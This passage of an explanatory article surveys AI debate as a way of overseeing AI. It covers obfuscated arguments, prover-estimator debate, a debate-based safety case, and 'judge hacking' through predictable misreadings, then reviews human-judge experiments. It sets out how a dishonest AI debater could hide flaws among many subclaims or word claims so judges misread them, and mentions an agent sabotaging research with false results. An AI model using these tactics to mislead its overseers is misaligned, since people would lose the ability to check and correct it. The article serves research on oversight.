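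The dishonest debater never needs to know which subclaims are false. For example, suppose the debater has to defend a false claim F and picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. The debater then argues for F from two subclaims, "A" and "A implies F". In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

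The debater can split each of these claims again using another statement with a 50% chance of being true, which leaves four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

Barnes and Christiano's evidence comes from their own debates, where participants had trouble finding the flaws in the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them.

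### Why the honest argument is long too

A judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments may be equally long. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. Two other honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. Even then, the debaters disagreed very little about any single claim, with probabilities of about 100% and 96% at most. The judge would therefore often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

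Part of the reason is that experts have concepts that laypeople lack. A physicist can settle many questions about icebergs using the principle that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. For a layperson, the debater may have to explain gravity, the upward push of the water and the smaller upward push of the air, and add up these forces. The physicist also trusts the principle partly from having used it on many problems, which a debater can't prove to the judge. The argument in lay terms may be much longer than the reasoning that convinced the physicist, and organised quite differently. The physicist may also find mistakes in it harder to spot.

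Barnes and Christiano concluded that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument justifying that confidence that a layperson can check step by step. An AI model that has learned its own concepts would be in the same position.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater would have trouble explaining the suspicion. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but the judge has no way to check that feeling.

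The problem also undermines the NEXP result for cross-examination, which assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters can compute only what a fast program can, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is a much smaller class, in which one side writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it quickly with the help of random choices. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar restriction, because it avoids obfuscated arguments by making a debater write out every step.

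### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps recursion but no longer requires the honest side to locate the mistake. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and chooses which one to discuss next. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. In earlier protocols, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack. A debate goes as follows:

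1. Alice answers a question with yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability. If the result matches Alice's answer, she gets a small reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
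4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would be true. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, her reward is 1 minus that probability if the claim comes out true, and 0 minus that probability if it comes out false. If she said it was too high, the signs are reversed. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
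5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. This verdict replaces the random draw.

Steps 2 to 4 work like a bet against Bob's probabilities. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and Bob gives this a 0% chance. Alice divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he says that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. So he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but all ten together a 0% chance, which agrees with his first answer.

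Alice now has to pick a range and bet. A bet that 90% is too low gains her 0.1 if the range is empty and loses her 0.9 if it contains the factor. If she can't tell the ranges apart either, she breaks even on average, because she is right nine times in ten. The opposite bet also breaks even. If she splits the range into ten again, Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being empty, and she still breaks even on average. She can profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the factor is, so she gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, which works because neither of them knows.

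The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't exploit by more than a small amount on average, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The amount depends heavily on how many subclaims she makes at once, because Bob has to consider every combination of them. One factor in the bound is 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the researchers assume q stays small.

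The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that corrects his probabilities step by step. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure on a hard question. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it does not show whether training would find him.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob's probabilities create a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose she gives a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion a 0% chance. His probability for each step is only one percentage point too low, so Alice can win very little by betting against it.

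The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are related.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies show a drug to be effective, when two-thirds of them do. If there are twelve studies and eight support the drug, the majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong studies is 8ε, so the chance that at least two are wrong is at most 4ε, which makes the argument 4-stable. A proof that fails if any of its twelve steps is wrong is only 12-stable.

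Stability also affects how the rewards grow. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so an honest Alice who loses a little early wins back more when Bob finally has to agree with the judge or contradict himself. For q subclaims and d rounds, basic recursive debate with a randomly chosen subclaim needs about qᵈ debates to catch a hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρᵈ debates to give a useful training signal. For the drug studies, with twelve subclaims and five rounds, that is about 1,024 debates instead of 248,832. However, the proof's bound on Bob's work includes the factor 2³ᵠ, which is about 69 billion for twelve subclaims.

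If Alice knows the right answer but can support it only with an unstable argument, she loses. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety, because Bob can still defeat false arguments, stable or not. But it also means the protocol can't be used for some questions whose answers both debaters know. These could include many of the physics questions, since a mistake in any one of many steps could also overturn the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano described.

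The researchers expect stability to be common where many uncertain pieces of evidence point the same way, and rare in mathematical proofs. They suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition used the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The result is about averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any particular debate.

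### What a safety case assumes about the judge

Even this protocol ends with a judge's verdict on a single claim. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine what would have to be true for such verdicts to make an AI system safe. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

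The sketch has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the agent will stay honest in use, and its few remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The researchers did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for all four.

To defend the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of every branch. That procedure is far too large to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following one branch. But if the full procedure gives a wrong answer, a debate that imitates it perfectly will give the same one.

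A term can have different definitions in different subclaims, and judges who see only the ends of the branches may not notice. Buhl and colleagues point out that cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate does not. Prover-estimator debate, which was designed for long arguments, therefore lacks some of the protection against ambiguity that Barnes and Christiano had added. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two.

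The judges can also give wrong verdicts. The sketch therefore assumes "good human input", which means that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of questions they will face. UK AISI, the government institute where Buhl and colleagues worked, describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Without good human input, debate replaces a hard question with a short one that the judge also gets wrong.

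In the sketch, an AI model imitates the human judges during training. The company therefore has to show both that people don't make too many systematic errors and that the model imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They were not worried about random errors, because those should cancel out over many debates.

### Why predictable errors are worse

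Suppose two judges each misread 10% of claims. The first errs at random, with a 10% chance of misreading any claim each time. The second always misreads one kind of sentence, which makes up a tenth of all claims, and reads everything else correctly.

"No crack is too small to ignore" is a sentence of this kind. Most readers take it as advice to pay attention to every crack and would probably accept it. Literally, it means that inspectors can ignore every crack, just as "No fee is too small to charge" means that a bank can charge every fee. A dishonest debater who gets the judge to accept the sentence could use the literal meaning to argue that a cracked bridge needs no repairs.

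| The debate ends with | Chance of a wrong verdict, random slips | Chance of a wrong verdict, predictable misreading |
|---|---|---|
| a claim chosen at random | 10% | 10% |
| the best of ten claims for the dishonest debater | 10% | 65% |
| a claim worded by the dishonest debater | 10% | 100% |
| the same wording, with five identical judges voting | 0.9% | 100% |

If two judges each misjudge 10% of claims, one at random and the other always the same claims, a test with randomly chosen claims would find them equally accurate. But a dishonest debater can look for claims that the second judge misreads, and there is about a 65% chance that at least one in ten randomly chosen claims will be one of these. If the debater can reword any claim so that this judge misreads it, the judge will be wrong every time. Adding more judges of the same type makes random errors rare but doesn't reduce the predictable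 ones.

The effect on training is even larger. With the first judge, an honest debater wins 90% of the time, so training still rewards honesty. With the second, training can teach a debater judge hacking, which here means winning every debate by using the right kind of sentence.

The example assumes that the dishonest debater controls where the debate ends, although an honest opponent might steer towards clearer claims or explain the sentence before the judge decides. The assumption fits prover-estimator debate, where Alice both writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Bob has little reason to object, because the last round compares his probability with the judge's verdict. If he knows that a claim is false and that the judge will accept it, he loses least by calling it almost certainly true. The theorem assumes that the judge's verdict is correct, so the debate can reach a false answer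 even when all the protocol's mathematics holds.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a related argument about using AI agents for safety research. Optimising the agents for approval leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make different mistakes from human researchers, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues may not help much.

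Having the judge read less doesn't help much. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, 23 bits were enough to judge a large circuit, but debate query complexity, which counts the bits the judge reads, assumes that the judge reads each one correctly. If each bit has an independent 1% chance of being misread, the judge will misread at least one of the 23 about 21% of the time. Rereading each bit can reduce random errors, but a debater who knows which bit the judge always misreads can still exploit that error.

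Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the assumption about judges mathematically. H represents human judgment as a probability for each possible answer to a question, since people don't always answer the same way. M is the overall procedure, including how the debate is organised, when it consults a person and how the judges have been trained. The method's safety depends on the claim that M(H), the procedure run with these fallible people, is safe. M can cope with random variation by asking enough people, but it also has to be safe when H is systematically wrong, which further answers from the same H won't correct.

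Developers could therefore improve either the judges or the procedure. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. In the example, an honest debater could block "No crack is too small to ignore." But debaters can block a kind of claim only after someone has noticed that people tend to get it wrong.

It is also hard to show that judges are good enough. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do badly on other questions. Where there are no known answers, researchers can test for known biases, but they would miss any that nobody has discovered. One known bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, treats as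 a challenge for scalable oversight in general. Buhl and colleagues also say that they don't know how low the rate of systematic error has to be. Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how to choose ε, the error level in Irving's assumption.

### The case for a jury

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to predictable judge errors and argue on theoretical grounds that juries could help. According to Carro and colleagues, who tested some of these ideas, the paper's main points are that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, that a diverse jury may reduce this risk, and that a larger jury does not help if its members share the same bias.

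The table above shows why identical judges don't help. Suppose instead that three judges each misread a different kind of claim, and that each kind makes up a tenth of all claims, independently of the others. A claim that fools one judge usually won't fool the other two, who outvote the first. A dishonest debater needs a claim that fools at least two judges, and only 2.8% of claims do.

This is a large improvement for a randomly chosen claim, but the debater can still search for one that fools the jury. With ten claims to choose from, the chance of finding one is about 25%, compared with 65% for a single judge. With a hundred claims, the chance of fooling the jury rises to 94%, even though the jury is right 97% of the time in ordinary tests. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to know how a jury does on the worst claims a debater could find,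 as well as on average ones.

Diversity is also hard to guarantee. Three people who speak different first languages may all misread the sentence about cracks, and three AI judges from different companies may have been trained on much the same text. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to adjust for judges' confidence, what kind of diversity matters, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether juries should mix people and AI models.

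*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a general problem with evidence that also applies to counting the votes of judges who share a bias. If ten safety tests all depend on the same mistaken assumption, ten good results are hardly better than one. The paper argues that existing protocols, including debate, may fail because they have no good way of combining such related evidence. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can represent these relations because he gives a probability to every combination of subclaims, but this also makes his task very demanding.

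### Two error bounds for a fallible checker

Most theory on debate treats human judgment as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow the person to make mistakes. They study a language model that defends one claim without an opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. They treat the exchange as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover (the model) answers questions from a limited verifier (the person), who accepts the claim only if the answers pass the verifier's checks.

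The main example is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and picks one at random. They then ask the model for the relevant entries and compare these with the original records. If a keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the same speaker's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the schedule.

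Passed checks count as evidence according to the formula

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects the claim.

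Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

- **False claims.** The organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.
- **True claims.** The organiser accepts a true claim with at least the probability obtained by multiplying, over all the checks, the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the organiser checks correctly. This requires that there is time for enough checks.

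The bounds pull in opposite directions. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one is another opportunity for a true claim to fail by accident. Suppose δ is 5%, and the model and the organiser each do their part correctly 99% of the time:

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | A true claim is accepted at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30% of the time |
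| 50% | 5 | 90% of the time |

The first row describes a schedule with twenty requirements and one conflict. Sixty random checks are more work than going through the list once, so the method is useful only if each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give a better case, multiplying large tables of numbers. Under their assumptions about how demanding each task is, five small random checks meet both targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not.

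An ordinary argument seldom comes with a list of requirements to sample at random. The claim must also be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout the review. Splitting an argument into small checks can introduce new errors. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

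Predictable misreading is a problem here too. The value of c must hold whatever the model writes, including answers worded to confuse the organiser. If the model finds a wording that the organiser always misreads, c is zero for that answer, q̄ is 1, and passing the check should add no evidence. An organiser who assumes that c is 99% will still count the pass as evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not measure c for real people, because their simulations used a second language model as the verifier.

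## Do human judges come closer to the truth by reading debates?

The safety arguments for debate assume that people judge well enough, and researchers began testing that assumption on a larger scale in 2022. Their first two experiments found that reading opposing arguments didn't help judges. Later experiments found that judges usually do better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser, but the size of the improvement varies a lot.

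### Arguments that added nothing

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

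The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with each question and could look through the whole story. They answered some questions with only the story, some with both sides' quotations as well, and some with the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments had no clear effect on accuracy. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

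Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because they didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added replies in a second experiment. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship with people on board. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship saying its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, then claimed that bounty hunters typically want their "captives" unharmed. The quotations were genuine, but the reply pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters or calls the passengers captives.

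Even replies as direct as this did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy. The 16 judges had done well in a pilot and had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and replies, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

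However, these judges could look things up in the story, which was a more reliable source than either writer. Debate is meant for questions where the judge has no such source.

### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions but didn't let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

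The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer 90% after two extra rounds scored about −0.25, while one who gave each answer 50% with no extra rounds scored −1. The logarithm rewarded honest probabilities, as did the scoring rule that Barnes and Christiano used for debaters. The penalty encouraged judges to stop when they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

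Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single human advised the judge. If debate had no advantage, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Judges' average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. When the adviser in a consultancy was dishonest, judges believed the wrong answer 40% of the time.

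Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could often reject them without hearing from an opponent. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when the AI adviser was dishonest, but only 74% when it was honest.

The comparison between people also has some weaknesses. The researchers introduced consultancy several months into the study, and the mix of participants changed over time. The judges were much more experienced at arguing than most people. Partial controls supported the main result, but the study still compared people within one small group.

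*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden text but used stronger language models as debaters. Its human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Carro and colleagues note that optimising the debaters to persuade made judges more accurate, which suggests that the extra skill helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones, at least when a hidden text could settle the question.

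### Why judges still picked the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read through the debates and consultancies that judges got wrong and labelled each with one or more causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so 8% of debates is only two. The causes most relevant to language were:

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
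| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | does not apply | 52% |
| The honest side didn't respond to the other debater | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge relied on superficial features of the honest side's style | 13% | 8% |
| The question turned on a slight difference in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

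Missing context was the most common of these in both formats, but for different reasons. In consultancy, a dishonest adviser could withhold the decisive passage, and the judge had to guess what to ask for. In debate, the opponent had read the story and could quote the passage, but sometimes didn't. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, and consultancy to get worse, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

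The judges also made avoidable mistakes. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements.

The list does not include evasion by dishonest debaters as a separate cause, though Barnes and colleagues often saw it in their physics debates. It was the honest debaters who failed to respond. Evasion may be harder when the questions are about a short story, because an opponent can answer a vague claim with a quotation.

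Differences in meaning caused few mistakes, but the experiment settled them in an unusual way, by asking the judge to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. If a question had two readings, the debaters could argue about which one the writer meant. In their feedback, debaters rated the marked answer as completely ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time. Outside an experiment, there is no answer key, and Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might persuade the judge to accept a reading that leads to a harmful answer.

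The researchers didn't tell judges to punish every lie, but judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious one. This could backfire, because a dishonest debater could persuade the judge that the honest one had lied. At least one debater arguing the honest side lied in the hope of winning.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debates were about obscure science-fiction stories, on which judges were unlikely to have strong opinions. In 91% of debates, judges started almost undecided, with a probability between 45% and 55%. Rahman and colleagues instead chose COVID-19, a topic on which people had already taken sides. They recruited 34 judges whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics, and tested them on 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A correct general view of COVID-19 isn't enough to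 judge such claims. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still misjudge whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

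| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. They emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, because those judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

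Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, though they were still overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure. According to two language models that classified the arguments, about two-thirds of debates used conflicting evidence, but only 7–8% used arguments in the category "inconsistencies and fallacies". Debaters therefore mostly answered evidence with other evidence, and judges rarely had to follow an explanation of why an argument was invalid. Exposing an ambiguous word requires that kind of explanation.

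### Keeping debaters apart

In the latest and largest study of human judges, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known science and technology. They recruited 507 participants online and used ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. Judges first chose between two general claims about a topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. Then they chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again.

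On supersonic aircraft, the correct specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic commercial flight wasn't viable. These statements are not direct opposites, so without further rules the debater defending the false one could say that "not viable" meant "not profitable", agree that Concorde flew, and end up close to its opponent's position.

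To prevent this, the researchers required each debater to keep to one general stance. The debater defending the false statement therefore had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the debate shown in the paper, it argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Its opponent could answer that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976.

The rule made the debates easier to judge, but it removed one of the main uses of ambiguity. Irving and colleagues found, using the digit images, that a liar who must commit to one false answer is easier to beat than one who doesn't have to. The rule has a similar effect here, so human judges might do worse if debaters could choose whichever reading suited them. Carro and colleagues didn't run the experiment without the rule. The rule would also be hard to apply outside an experiment, because somebody would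 have to write a suitable general claim for each side and check that the debaters kept to it.

### How much did the debates help?

The main result comes from 92 of the participants, of whom 41.3% chose the correct statement before reading a debate and 57.6% did afterwards (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen switched to the correct answer and four away from it. Among the 80 judges who had a single consultant instead, 16 switched to the correct answer and 18 away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in the debate group.

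The final accuracies are less impressive than the change. With two answers to choose from, 53 correct judges out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Nor is it clearly better than the 39 out of 80 who were right after a consultancy. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion, which gives a better idea of the typical effect:

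| What judges did | Number of judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | none |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Overall, these 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about ten points instead of sixteen. Judges in all three groups improved, but only the first group's improvement was significant on its own. Most judges who started with the wrong general belief still chose the wrong statement at the end, although in the first group these judges' accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

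In another condition, the researchers asked 89 judges about a related statement after the debate. For example, a judge who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed how judges understood the topic, they should have done better on this question too. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the related one afterwards, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction).

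Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because judges' final accuracy was almost the same as when they answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

### Votes and discussions

To test juries, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. The judges never met, and the researchers counted their votes afterwards. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them when votes counted equally, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by each judge's confidence. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

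The rise to 65.3% measures how reading debates changed the accuracy of the groups' weighted votes. Weighted voting itself seems to have added about four points, since individual judges in the debate and discussion conditions were right 61.3% of the time after reading. Weighting by confidence makes sense because confident judges were more often right. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

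Discussion did little or nothing to improve accuracy when groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. This is some evidence on whether jurors should talk before they vote, a question that Voudouris and colleagues left open.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models knew far more than the human judges from the start, and debate had mixed effects:

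| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. This claim is about improvement, and five of the six models were still right much more often than people were. That was probably because the facts were in their training data, which also left them less room to improve.

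To make the models more like uncertain people, the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with the false belief. But the researchers also told the models to change their minds if they were given good enough reasons, so some of these results may reflect how a model balances the two instructions.

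Panels of models didn't reliably help either. Weighted voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy only from 52.5% to 55.3%, and larger panels did no better. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus wasn't required, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven different judges improved during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the judges differed in both their models and their invented personalities, so it is unclear which of these helped.

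Rahman and colleagues got better results from models on their COVID-19 claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. It was right 78.5% of the time when it was given a human judge's background and beliefs to imitate and the debaters knew them too.

### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems can persuade people when nobody argues back. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included almost 19,000 conversations, AI systems outperformed elite debaters and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But a donation is neither true nor false, so we can learn little from the fundraising result about whether truth is easier to defend.

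Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can spot false arguments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an assigned answer. If people are good at spotting false arguments, an adviser should have a "truth advantage", meaning it persuades them more often when its answer is correct.

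In the first experiment, each participant's last conversation was about a question on which they had very little confidence. GPT-4.5 persuaded participants 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. True answers had no advantage on such questions in the second experiment either. People who know almost nothing about a question apparently have little to check an argument against, and a judge of superhuman debaters would be in the same position.

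A truth advantage did appear on questions where participants were already confident. In the first conversations of these two experiments, the model succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers on the same kind of question. People persuaded others of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33%. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, and its smaller truth advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

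In the third experiment, the model tried to talk participants out of the correct answer they were most confident about. Their confidence in that answer averaged 95%. When participants never learned whether its earlier advice had been right, the model succeeded 38% of the time after four correct pieces of advice and 48% after four wrong ones. The difference was not significant, so a bad record did not protect people. When participants got feedback after each answer, the model's success rate after four wrong pieces of advice fell to 21%.

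These one-sided results don't show how well people would judge if the adviser had an opponent. Suppose an AI adviser can persuade people 80% of the time, whichever answer it defends. If judges respond only to fluency, two such advisers arguing opposite sides will cancel out, and the judge will be right only half the time. But if the honest adviser can point to a flaw the judge can check, the judge may be right almost every time. The 80% figure is consistent with both cases, because a one-sided conversation has no opponent to point out the flaw.

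The study by Rahman and colleagues gives some idea of the difference an opponent makes, because it used the same model in both roles. Their figures for judges with mainstream views work out as follows:

| What the judge heard | Right at first, then changed to wrong | Wrong at first, then changed to right |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant arguing against the judge's first answer | 61% | 78% |
| A debate between both sides | 13% | 43% |

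Adding an opponent prevented most of the harm that a dishonest consultant did, but also made it harder for the side with the right answer to correct mistaken judges. Debate therefore helps most when judges often start out right, or when nobody knows whether a lone consultant would be honest.

Debate rules can also limit the large amount of information that Hackenburg and colleagues thought made AI systems so persuasive. If both sides have the same word limit, as they did in the study by Carro and colleagues, neither can win by writing more. But a short limit leaves less space for explaining what a word means, which was already a problem in the physics debates at OpenAI.

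### Debaters who learn what fools people

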